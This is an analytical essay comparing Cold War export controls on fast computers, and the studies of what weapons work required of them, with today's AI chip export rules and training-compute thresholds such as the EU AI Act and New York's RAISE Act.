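# Computer Export Controls and AI Compute: What Past Fears About Computing Power Show About AI Risk

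## What is being compared, and why

Since the late 1940s the United States and its allies have restricted exports of fast computers. Officials feared that rival states would use the machines to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes and track submarines. Until the mid-1980s the restrictions covered nearly every computer bound for a communist country. After that they applied mainly to computers rated above a certain speed, and governments raised that limit repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. In October 2022 the United States began to apply similar rules to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have since attached legal duties to AI models that took more than a set amount of computing to train. People on both sides of the argument about AI now cite the older controls as a precedent.

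One popular version of the comparison concerns an Apple computer. In January 2024 Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over new technology, recalled that Apple had advertised its 1999 Power Mac G4 as too fast to export freely. The essay compared that restriction with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set reporting requirements for models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and suggested that in fifty years people may laugh at both ("Assuming AI hasn't killed us all by then"). A reworked version, Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*, ends by saying that people may either chuckle or regret a missed chance to regulate.

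The technology-policy analyst James Lewis also draws on the 1990s, but for a different purpose, in *H200* (2026), named after an Nvidia AI chip whose sale to China was then in dispute. Lewis lists that decade's computer limits among the export controls that hurt American industry without holding rivals back. Buyers got around the limits by combining slower chips that needed no licence, and the thresholds kept becoming outdated. Lewis expects the AI chip controls to end in much the same way and to leave China with a stronger chip industry.

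### Two lessons from one history

Both essays make the old limits look foolish, but they draw different lessons. Pessimists Archive treats the danger as imaginary. A gigaflop, a billion floating-point operations per second, was once treated as enough computing power to count as a weapon, and by the essay's figures an iPhone 15 Pro has two thousand times as much. Lewis thinks the danger was real but the control did not work. He complains that older chips could stand in for newer ones in "militarily useful applications", which would make no sense if computing had no military use. He accepts that export controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but not by enough to justify the cost.

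Whether an export control worked and whether the danger behind it was real are separate questions. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian firms sold the Soviet Union restricted computer-controlled metal-cutting equipment. Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes how the equipment was passed off in the paperwork as civilian spare parts and older, uncontrolled models. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder to find, so the control's failure is part of the evidence that the danger was real. The early Western embargo lists, by contrast, included typewriters, and even a perfectly enforced ban on typewriters would have made nobody safer.

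If the danger is imaginary, a government can drop the control without replacing it. If the danger is real but the control leaks, the government has to look for a better control or a defence that does not depend on withholding hardware. So even if the speed limits of the 1990s failed, AI compute could still be dangerous, and even if weapons designers badly wanted supercomputers, a ban on chip exports might not hold.

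Some writers also consider the controls a success. Galeev and Sastry conclude that the Cold War embargo worked "for all intents and purposes", though they describe weak enforcement and much smuggling. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, called the computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and knew of few cases in which an adversary had secretly acquired and used a Western machine. Those few cases are hard to reconcile with Galeev and Sastry's list of smuggled mainframes and supercomputers.

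*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, and credits export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. Unlike enriched uranium, however, computing had a mass consumer market that pushed its price down every year. Choosing either the Mac or uranium as the precedent settles much of the argument before any evidence about AI is considered.

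### Licences, clusters, and two ways of counting

A computer that forecasts the weather can also help to design a warhead. Products with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use items, and in the United States the Commerce Department licenses their export under rules separate from those for arms. The General Accounting Office's testimony *Export Controls* (2000) describes the department's job as weighing commercial interests against national security. Retellings of the Power Mac story are therefore wrong to call the computer a "munition", as they often do.

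Before exporting a computer, a seller checks its rated performance and destination against the rules. If the computer is below the hardware threshold for that destination, the seller may ship it without a licence, or under a licence exception after certifying that the conditions are met. Above the threshold, the seller must apply for a licence. Officials can refuse or agree on terms. In the early 1990s, the terms for a supercomputer could include round-the-clock surveillance and audits of how the machine had been used.

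US export controls depended on a computer's destination as well as its speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes the country tiers that applied from 1996. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while exports to Iran and North Korea were likely to be refused. For Russia, China, India and Pakistan, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for military buyers and 7,000 for all other buyers.

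The official term for a machine above the limit was "high-performance computer". McLoughlin and Fergusson define this as either a single supercomputer or "a cluster of easily available, high-end workstations or personal computers". A workstation is a powerful desktop machine for engineers and designers. In a cluster, a network and software join separate computers so that each works on part of one problem at the same time. US military researchers had combined computers in this way since the 1960s, but the practice spread to commercial users in the 1990s, and the cost of high performance fell with it. The worry of the 1990s was more about cheap machines, though some retellings say governments feared clustered mainframes, the large central computers of banks and ministries. A regulator can keep track of a few dozen supercomputers far more easily than millions of personal computers from dozens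 of makers.

The graphics hardware that first ran into export limits was in workstations and games consoles, before graphics processing units (GPUs) mattered for AI. A GPU draws images by doing many simple calculations in parallel, which also suits simulation and AI. Goodman and colleagues recall that Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, the company behind the computer effects in *Jurassic Park*, in early 1993. An employee pressed him to lift the supercomputer limit because the firm's workstations now exceeded it. By the end of the decade, graphics accelerators had their own place on the dual-use list, as shown in *Expansion of License Exception CIV Eligibility for “Microprocessors”* (1999) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, which then had a different name.

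The Power Mac comparison also mixes rates with a total. The MTOPS limits and the Mac's gigaflop were rates, meaning the number of operations a machine performs each second (FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second). The 10^26 in Biden's order was a total, meaning the number of operations (FLOP) that go into a whole task, such as training a model. Pessimists Archive wrote of AI "trained on hardware exceeding" that figure, as if it were a speed. At one gigaflop, a computer would need 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years, to perform 10^26 operations.

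Biden's order also included a rate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) records a second trigger, for data centres with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A centre of that size running at full capacity would reach the training threshold in under twelve days.

The difference matters legally because a rate is a property of hardware, which customs officers can stop, while a total is a property of an activity, which a developer can carry out quickly on many chips or slowly on few. The order's training threshold required developers to report but did not ban any exports, and the order is now defunct, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* notes. The European Union still has a training-compute threshold, at 10^25 operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats such thresholds separately from export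 controls on hardware. The chip export rule, rather than the training threshold, is the true successor to the MTOPS limit. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-based controls persist largely because they suit the habits of export agencies, which write rules as thresholds and enforce them by licensing shipments.

### From CoCom to the chip rules

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was founded in 1949. Its members, 17 by the end, kept a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and could block one another's exports. The first large loosening of the controls on computers came in January 1985, when the US Commerce Department lifted them for early personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT. Manufacturers around the world were making millions of these machines, and officials had concluded that they could not control where the machines went.

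Japanese firms had begun to build their own supercomputers, which complicated US controls at the top of the market. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales, including sales to countries outside the communist bloc. For seven years the agreement covered the ten or so fastest machines, listed by name. In June 1991 a performance threshold replaced the list, and any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. In its announcement, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991), the White House cited concern "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles".

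CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after its adversary had ceased to exist. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own account, 33 founding states agreed on the terms of this successor to CoCom in July 1996. The Arrangement is a looser body whose members exchange information about transfers of arms and dual-use goods. The Arms Control Association points out that joining is voluntary, there is no single target, and no member has a veto.

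By 2002 the American limit for China and Russia had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which is also a rate.

The current series of rules began on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they are meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. It formally withdrew most of the scheme in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

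The new rule covers customers who rent computing in another country's data centre and never take delivery of a chip, a case that hardly arose under the MTOPS limits. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required when a data centre gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of processing performance. Performance is added up across "linked data centers" that share their work as one system, so regulators again have to decide when separate machines count as one computer, this time for whole data centres.

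### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues worked out in 1995 what has to be true for a computer export control to make sense. They named three premises:

1. Some problem of great importance to national security requires high-performance computing, and without it nobody can solve the problem, except in a badly degraded form.
2. A country of concern has the scientific and military means to pursue that problem.
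3. The computers have features that allow effective control.

If either of the first two is false, the policy has no justification. If the third is false, the policy may be desirable but governments cannot carry it out.

The computing power a problem "requires" often depends on how soon the answer is needed. A codebreaking machine that takes a month to find a key is little use if the message matters only today. The second premise is about everything besides the computer. A state that can design an advanced fighter on a supercomputer gains little if its factories cannot build one. The third premise involves factors such as a machine's size, how many are made, how many dealers handle it, and whether buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere, which export officials call foreign availability.

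On this scheme, Lewis's lesson is that the third premise is false, while the Pessimists Archive lesson needs the first or second to be false. But Goodman and colleagues saw that the first premise can fail even when the danger is real. The computing needed for a fixed problem stays the same or falls as software improves, while the fastest computer anyone can buy without restriction keeps getting faster. Eventually an unrestricted computer is enough for the weapons work, which is as dangerous as before. Only evidence that the work never needed much computing, or that no country of concern could have used the results, would support the claim that there was nothing to fear.

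The premises must also all be true of the same application. The follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), judged controls on hardware still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It found plenty of military uses for computers, but had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that a lack of controllable computers would severely hold back.

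The evidence about AI has to pass the same test, premise by premise, with some changes of wording. For the first premise, the question is whether any catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate mass killing or damage on that scale, requires a model that only very large amounts of compute can train or run. The second premise is now broader, because the controls of the 1990s chiefly targeted states with laboratories and weapons programmes, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes keeping chips from "rogue actors", who may have neither. On the third, AI chips are in one respect easier to control than personal computers were, because their supply depends on a few firms, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that export controls will lose their leverage if supply becomes less concentrated. A premise about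 the features of a computer must now cover remote access too, since someone who rents computing power in a foreign data centre imports nothing.

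## Technical studies of what weapons work required of computers

When the White House announced the 195-MTOPS threshold in 1991, it listed nuclear weapons first among the dangers. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the belief behind that choice, that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power, "is not and never was true". The designers of the first atomic bombs used mechanical calculators. An ordinary personal computer in 1995 was much more powerful than anything they had, and was enough for a basic design.

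Goodman and colleagues thought the value of a fast computer depended on whether a country wanted its first nuclear weapon, a more advanced one, or confidence that its old ones still worked. They did not conclude that the controls were pointless.

### First weapons, advanced weapons and ageing stockpiles

Fast computers hardly matter for building a first nuclear weapon. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, reached the same view in a study completed in June 1998. The General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress, summarised the study that September in two reports, both titled *Export Controls*. A new nuclear state could probably make only rudimentary weapons of fairly simple design, and personal computers were adequate for those. The computer limits could therefore contribute very little to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, a purpose stated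 in the 1991 announcement.

A more advanced weapon requires more computing power and more of the other resources too. Goodman and colleagues estimated that it would take at least 1,500 MTOPS, which by 1995 was already well within the range they thought could not be controlled. The country would also have to conduct nuclear tests and use the results in its computer models. Without test data, they thought, no computer of the time was likely to be enough.

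The largest demand for computing comes from countries that have nuclear weapons but have stopped testing them. The United States stopped in 1992. By 1998, according to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998), the Energy Department planned to spend nearly $2.5 billion on simulation through 2004 and wanted a computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second by then. Both the weapons and the scientists who had designed them were aging. Goodman and colleagues agreed that maintaining confidence in an untested stockpile would take the most powerful computers available, but noted that other countries might choose simpler safety measures that needed far less computing.

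The first premise, that some vital problem cannot be solved without a fast computer, is therefore strongest for established nuclear powers that have given up testing and weakest for the would-be nuclear states and terrorist groups that many people had in mind when they worried about proliferation.

### Why better simulations need faster computers

A simulation of an explosion, an aircraft or the weather divides space into small cells and time into short steps, and calculates what happens in every cell at every step. If a modeller halves the width of the cells, a three-dimensional model has eight times as many. The modeller usually has to halve the time steps too, so the work grows sixteenfold. Adding a dimension increases the work even more. A square grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a million cells, while a cubic one has a billion.

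The Cox Committee, a U.S. House select committee that reported in 1999 on China's acquisition of American military technology, compared the computing needs of two kinds of weather forecast. A typical global model with a resolution of 75 miles ran on a workstation of about 200 MTOPS, while a typical tactical model with a resolution of 30 miles needed more than 10,000 MTOPS. The two models served different purposes, but the finer one needed at least fifty times the speed for two and a half times the resolution.

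Nuclear weapons are a harder case than the weather. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of the weapons laboratories' computing needs, describes how early designers simplified their calculations to one or two dimensions because their computers could not handle more. Those calculations could not predict how a new design would behave, so scientists calibrated them against underground tests. The calibrated calculations worked for small changes to a tested weapon but were unreliable for larger ones. Real weapons, though, are three-dimensional. As their materials age and manufacturers stop making some of those materials, the stockpile gradually moves away from what the tests covered. Without new tests, the laboratories must rely on more detailed simulation to find out whether the differences matter.

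According to the National Academies, how much computing the laboratories need depends on the goal. Weapons scientists routinely run approximate models and compare the results with experiments. A simulation that fully resolved every relevant physical process is "currently out of reach" and would typically need more than an exascale computer, which performs 10^18 operations per second. Governments cannot use the physics to identify a speed at which weapons work becomes possible, because faster computers keep allowing more detailed simulations.

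### The Cox Committee's figures

The Cox Committee said that a complete three-dimensional model required a computer of one million MTOPS or more, and that such models were critical for maintaining a stockpile and for assessing major changes to a warhead without testing. A two-dimensional model might be good enough for smaller changes. Computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for that, although "their precise utility for such applications is unclear". The committee conceded that computers of this class were "not necessary to design nuclear warheads".

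One million MTOPS is 10^12 operations per second. The Energy Department's target for 2004 was a hundred times higher, and an exascale computer is about a million times faster. The committee's figure is best read as a rough estimate of the speed at which full three-dimensional work could begin.

At the time, the fastest computers American companies had exported to China were rated at about 10,000 MTOPS, one hundredth of that figure. The export limits for China's military and civilian buyers both fell within the range where the committee could not say how much a computer would help a weapons designer, far below the range where it called computers critical.

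The committee worried about the lower range partly because of espionage. It had concluded that China had stolen design information on American warheads, and it thought that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help China use that information without further tests. This fear is more specific and more reasonable than the general one about supercomputers and bombs, but it depends on the theft as much as on the computers.

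The committee also judged that China had already been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but it acknowledged in the same chapter that information about China's military use of such computers was limited. It offered little evidence of what China had done with them, although it estimated in some detail what each class of computer could do.

### Test data, software and materials

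According to the auditors' report *Export Controls*, the Energy Department's 1998 study found that the benefit of a faster computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear devices in May 1998, which gave them results to check their computer models against. The department thought these results might allow both countries to make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range.

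Russia had the least to gain from more computing power because it had already tested so much, though computers could add to its confidence in its stockpile. China had the most to gain, particularly if a ban stopped all testing. The Cox Committee reported the Energy Department's view that a China bound by the test ban would need fast computers more than any other nation. The committee also judged that stolen American test data would greatly reduce the computing power China needed. Because test data and computing power can partly substitute for each other, no single MTOPS figure describes what nuclear weapons work requires in every country.

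Software was another obstacle. Weapons scientists call their simulation programs codes, and a code is only useful once somebody has validated it by checking its results against reality. According to Science & Technology Review (1998), the magazine of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, developers of the new American codes had to remove old simplifications, make the codes run efficiently on new kinds of computer, and validate them with non-nuclear experiments and archived test data. The work took a coordinated effort by more than a hundred people. The programme spent two dollars on software for every dollar it spent on hardware, so a country that bought only the hardware would have lacked the more expensive part. The Cox Committee thought that China was further behind in software for high-performance computers than in the computers themselves.

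Outside the nuclear field, manufacturing often mattered more than calculation. Goodman and colleagues thought that advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle to building a stealth aircraft than computing power. Quiet submarines also required advanced materials, as well as computer-controlled machine tools like the smuggled metal-cutting equipment that helped to quieten Soviet submarines.

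### What engineers used and what they needed

Codebreaking had been the other traditional reason for controlling supercomputers, but Goodman and colleagues concluded that it could no longer justify an export threshold. A codebreaker who tries every possible key can divide the keys among many cheap computers working independently. By then the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, had withdrawn from the debate over computer exports, although it gave the health of the US computer industry as its reason.

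That left conventional weapons and military operations, where the Defense Department had many programs using fast computers. Goodman and colleagues drew on a department database of about 700 of these programs. The database mostly recorded which computers people used and hoped to buy, rather than which ones they needed. Programs tend to buy the best machine they can afford, and engineers then add detail to their models until it feels slow again.

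The researchers interviewed some of the engineers and asked for the least powerful computer that would have been sufficient. They had about three months for the whole study, so they could interview engineers for only a small fraction of the programs. The engineers were not used to the question, and the researchers warned that the answers "may be rather subjective". The interviews are still the best evidence available of what the programs needed. The table gives some of the results from Goodman and colleagues.

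| Work | Computer used (MTOPS) | Least powerful computer thought sufficient (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| One competing design for the stealth bomber programme | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| One candidate for a joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Modelling sound in shallow water | 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |

The gap between the computing power weapons designers had and the minimum they needed varies widely. Senior scientists at Lockheed, which built the F-117A, later said how much computing power would just have met its designers' requirements. The designers had more than two hundred times that amount. Goodman and colleagues attribute the aircraft's flat facets to the radar frequencies it had to evade, and call the popular explanation, that the computers of the day could not handle curves, a myth.

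The F-22's designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues say that the older IBM mainframe "could probably have been used again", but that the Cray was more economical because long calculations leave expensive engineers and facilities idle. They also say that nobody could design an aircraft of this type without high-performance computing, because lesser machines could not process the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the IBM would have produced a cruder design. Either way, the case gave little support to the export controls by 1995, because the Cray was slower than the 1,500-MTOPS threshold then in force and much slower than the 4,000-to-5,000-MTOPS computers that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable.

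Some weapons work does seem to have needed powerful computers. One submarine programme used a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS to simulate how sound travels through structures and water. Each run took 10 to 20 hours, and the designers had to repeat it at least 2,000 times, or two to five years of continuous computing. The software did not divide well among many processors. Goodman and colleagues saw little chance that a country of concern could repeat this work on computers that were not export-controlled.

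Other needs depended on how long the user was willing to wait. A program for developing new submarine-detection sensors took one night on a parallel computer. On a cluster of workstations it could have taken up to two weeks and lost some accuracy, which the study calls unacceptable "by U.S. standards". A poorer navy might well have accepted it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, wrote in August 1995 that a user short of computing power would let the program run longer or settle for less detail.

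American practice can also understate what another country would need. The United States could check its models against a long record of nuclear tests, and a country with few tests might need a faster computer to reach the same confidence. A list of the computers American programs use is therefore a poor guide to another country's needs, which could be lower or higher. In a chart of this kind published by the Cox Committee, nearly 44 per cent of the defence programs ran on computers below 7,000 MTOPS, but the committee stressed that many critical programs ran above that level. It also accepted that the speed of the computer a program uses does not show how important the program is.

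### The missing evidence about other countries

The main criticism of the 1995 Stanford study was that it contained little about the countries the controls were aimed at. The General Accounting Office noted in *Export Controls* that the government had asked for an assessment of how well countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the study discussed only American uses. The auditors also found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that computers of a certain speed were uncontrollable. They did not evaluate the study's successor.

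Seymour Goodman, the study's principal author, answered that the US government did not gather such information systematically, so there was too little to make the assessment. The study had recommended collecting it. Three years later, the 1998 Stanford study again described which countries could use computers for which military purposes as a critical issue. According to the auditors' other *Export Controls* report, the 1998 study found that the executive branch had still provided little information.

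The auditors' experience supports Goodman. They asked officials at the Defense Department and other agencies how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons, and the officials had no information to give. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat before the government relaxed the controls, because nobody had told it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered material on how countries of concern could use computers in nuclear weapons work, but the Commerce Department said this material played no part in the decision. It is fair to criticize Goodman's study for leaving out part of the assigned work, but the government had not done that work either.

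With so little evidence, government departments could hold opposite views. The Commerce Department told the auditors that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that computing power was secondary in many military applications. When the auditors asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the 1995 Stanford study, which had offered a similar point as a conjecture. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies, by contrast, described high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare.

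Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office addressed the disagreement before a Senate subcommittee in September 1998. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Johnson accepted that it "may be true" that many modern American weapons were designed with less powerful computers, but thought that the Commerce Department's position conflicted with the Pentagon's duty to identify critical technologies. The two views are more compatible than Johnson suggested. Better computers can help a weapons programme a great deal even when something else limits its progress, and an export control is likely to change the result only if computing power is the limit.

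By the end of the decade, officials had largely stopped looking for a speed that separated dangerous computers from harmless ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that military applications existed across a range of MTOPS levels and that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between them.

### From a plausible use to a different outcome

Nearly all of these studies start with a military task, identify the kind of computer American scientists use for it, and assess whether another country could do the same with a similar machine. When done carefully, this kind of analysis can show that a use is plausible. The Energy Department's findings on China are a good example because they take account of the country's existing weapons, its test record and the prospect of a test ban. They give a government a sensible reason to be careful about what it sells.

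These studies do not show that China's weapons would have been worse, or would have arrived later, if it had been unable to buy the computers. To show that, an analyst would have to know what the Chinese designers would have done instead. They might have run the same programs for longer, accepted a less efficient warhead with a wider safety margin, resumed testing, or relied more heavily on stolen data. These choices have different drawbacks, some of which would have been minor. The Stanford authors and the Cox Committee both lacked the information to say which choice was likely.

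The same difficulty affects even the submarine example, where the need for a supercomputer seems clearest. Goodman and colleagues give good reasons to think that a rival navy could not have repeated those 2,000 runs on the computers it could freely buy. But its submarines might not have been noisier as a result, since its engineers could also have built scale models and listened to them.

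## The argument that AI training compute creates dangerous capability

A warhead simulation has one purpose, and a weapons scientist can estimate what a faster computer would add to it. The argument about AI compute is less direct. Training with more compute usually produces a model that is better at nearly everything, and some of those improvements could help an attacker. If so, a very large training run is an early sign of danger that a government can notice before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

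Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter commentary from when OpenAI's GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to watch, because the best language models had always been the ones trained with the most compute. The writer accepted that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon, but thought later models might give bad actors real help.

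Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, break the argument into three correlations. More training compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors go with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. They support compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because none of the correlations is perfect and their weaknesses add up.

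### Scaling laws and the arithmetic of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's average prediction error is called its loss. Developers then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

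A model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining error that better training could remove, so each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Scaling laws describe past models and may not hold for the next one.

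The compute itself is easy to estimate. To predict a token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, the formula for training compute becomes 120 times the square of the number of parameters. For 10^26 operations, this gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. For 10^25, it gives roughly 0.3 trillion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. Many developers instead train a smaller model on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Some models also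 use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of them a year. They estimate that such a run would cost $70 million on newer chips at 2024 rental prices, though they admit that their price assumption is rather optimistic. The estimate excludes staff and the experiments before the final run.

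Compute predicts a model's loss more reliably than loss predicts its capabilities, or than capabilities predict risk. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and researchers have seen larger models do worse on some tasks. Capabilities can also seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer. The risk a capability creates depends on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A developer may predict a planned model's loss quite accurately and still have little idea whether it will help anyone make a weapon, which only tests of misuse can show.

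### What the legal thresholds require

Governments turned the argument into law by basing duties on the total number of operations used to train a model. The table shows the four main cases. It follows Heim and Koessler's account of the duties under the American order and the European act, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) for New York's RAISE Act.

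| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government of training plans, report how the weights are protected, share the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties in application since August 2025 |
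| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; large developers also register and publish a safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These measures require developers who train a model above the threshold to look for dangers and report them, but none forbids the training. Under the EU act, such a model is also legally presumed to pose systemic risk.

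New York's law comes closest to putting the whole argument into statute. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that materially contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One listed route is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both New York and California, the heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as compute, since they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

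Lawmakers also have to decide which compute to count. A recital in the EU act includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning in 2024 usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeated it so often that measuring it each time would have been a burden. They acknowledged that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's capability as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

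### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Supporters of thresholds argue, in part, that compute is easy to count and control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, identifies four useful properties. Large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Whoever holds the chips can prevent others from using them. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is narrow, with Nvidia holding over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs and TSMC making most of the world's advanced AI chips.

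Algorithms are much harder to control than compute, because anyone can copy a published method. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. All of this supports Goodman and colleagues' third premise for computer export controls, that governments can control the thing in question, but it does not show that the danger comes from compute.

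Heim and Koessler make a weaker claim about compute than many summaries of their paper suggest. They want regulators to use it as an "initial filter" to pick out a few models for closer study. Tests of what those models can do should then determine the safeguards. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. A crude measure is acceptable at this stage if it costs little to obtain and is available early. Compute meets both conditions, since a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

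The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the measure was good enough even for that. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. No model then in use exceeded the American threshold, so the rule rested on predictions about future models, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Known harms that grow with model size, such as repeating private data from the training text, already occurred in models far below either threshold.

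Hooker also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But the difference in size overstates the difference in training compute, which also depends on the amount of data, and this weakens the example as evidence against compute thresholds. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Falcon had over twenty times as many parameters but, by the six-operations rule, only about five times the training compute. That is still a significant gap, and better data and methods more than made up for it within about a year.

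Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, but their proposals differ little in practice. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a fixed share of new models, and a risk index built from several measures. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. They disagree mainly about how fast the link between compute and capability would weaken. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, while Hooker thought it was already weakening.

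*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a pragmatic proxy, arguing that tests for known dangerous capabilities will miss dangers nobody has thought of. It recommends letting regulators revise the threshold quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU act. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that 165 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. If the thresholds stay where they are, that implies a lot of paperwork for models that may be unremarkable by then.

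Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork, but better methods let developers build a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Hooker's self-adjusting threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would miss a dangerous model once developers could train it with little compute.

### How fast the required compute falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly that happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute in this way:

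capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k describes how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b describes the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but used the same methods and data. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about one sixth each year.

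The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a factor of one, meaning no improvement, to fifty. One Llama family alone gives a factor of four and another gives twenty. The researchers could not explain the newest family's high figure and were suspicious of it.

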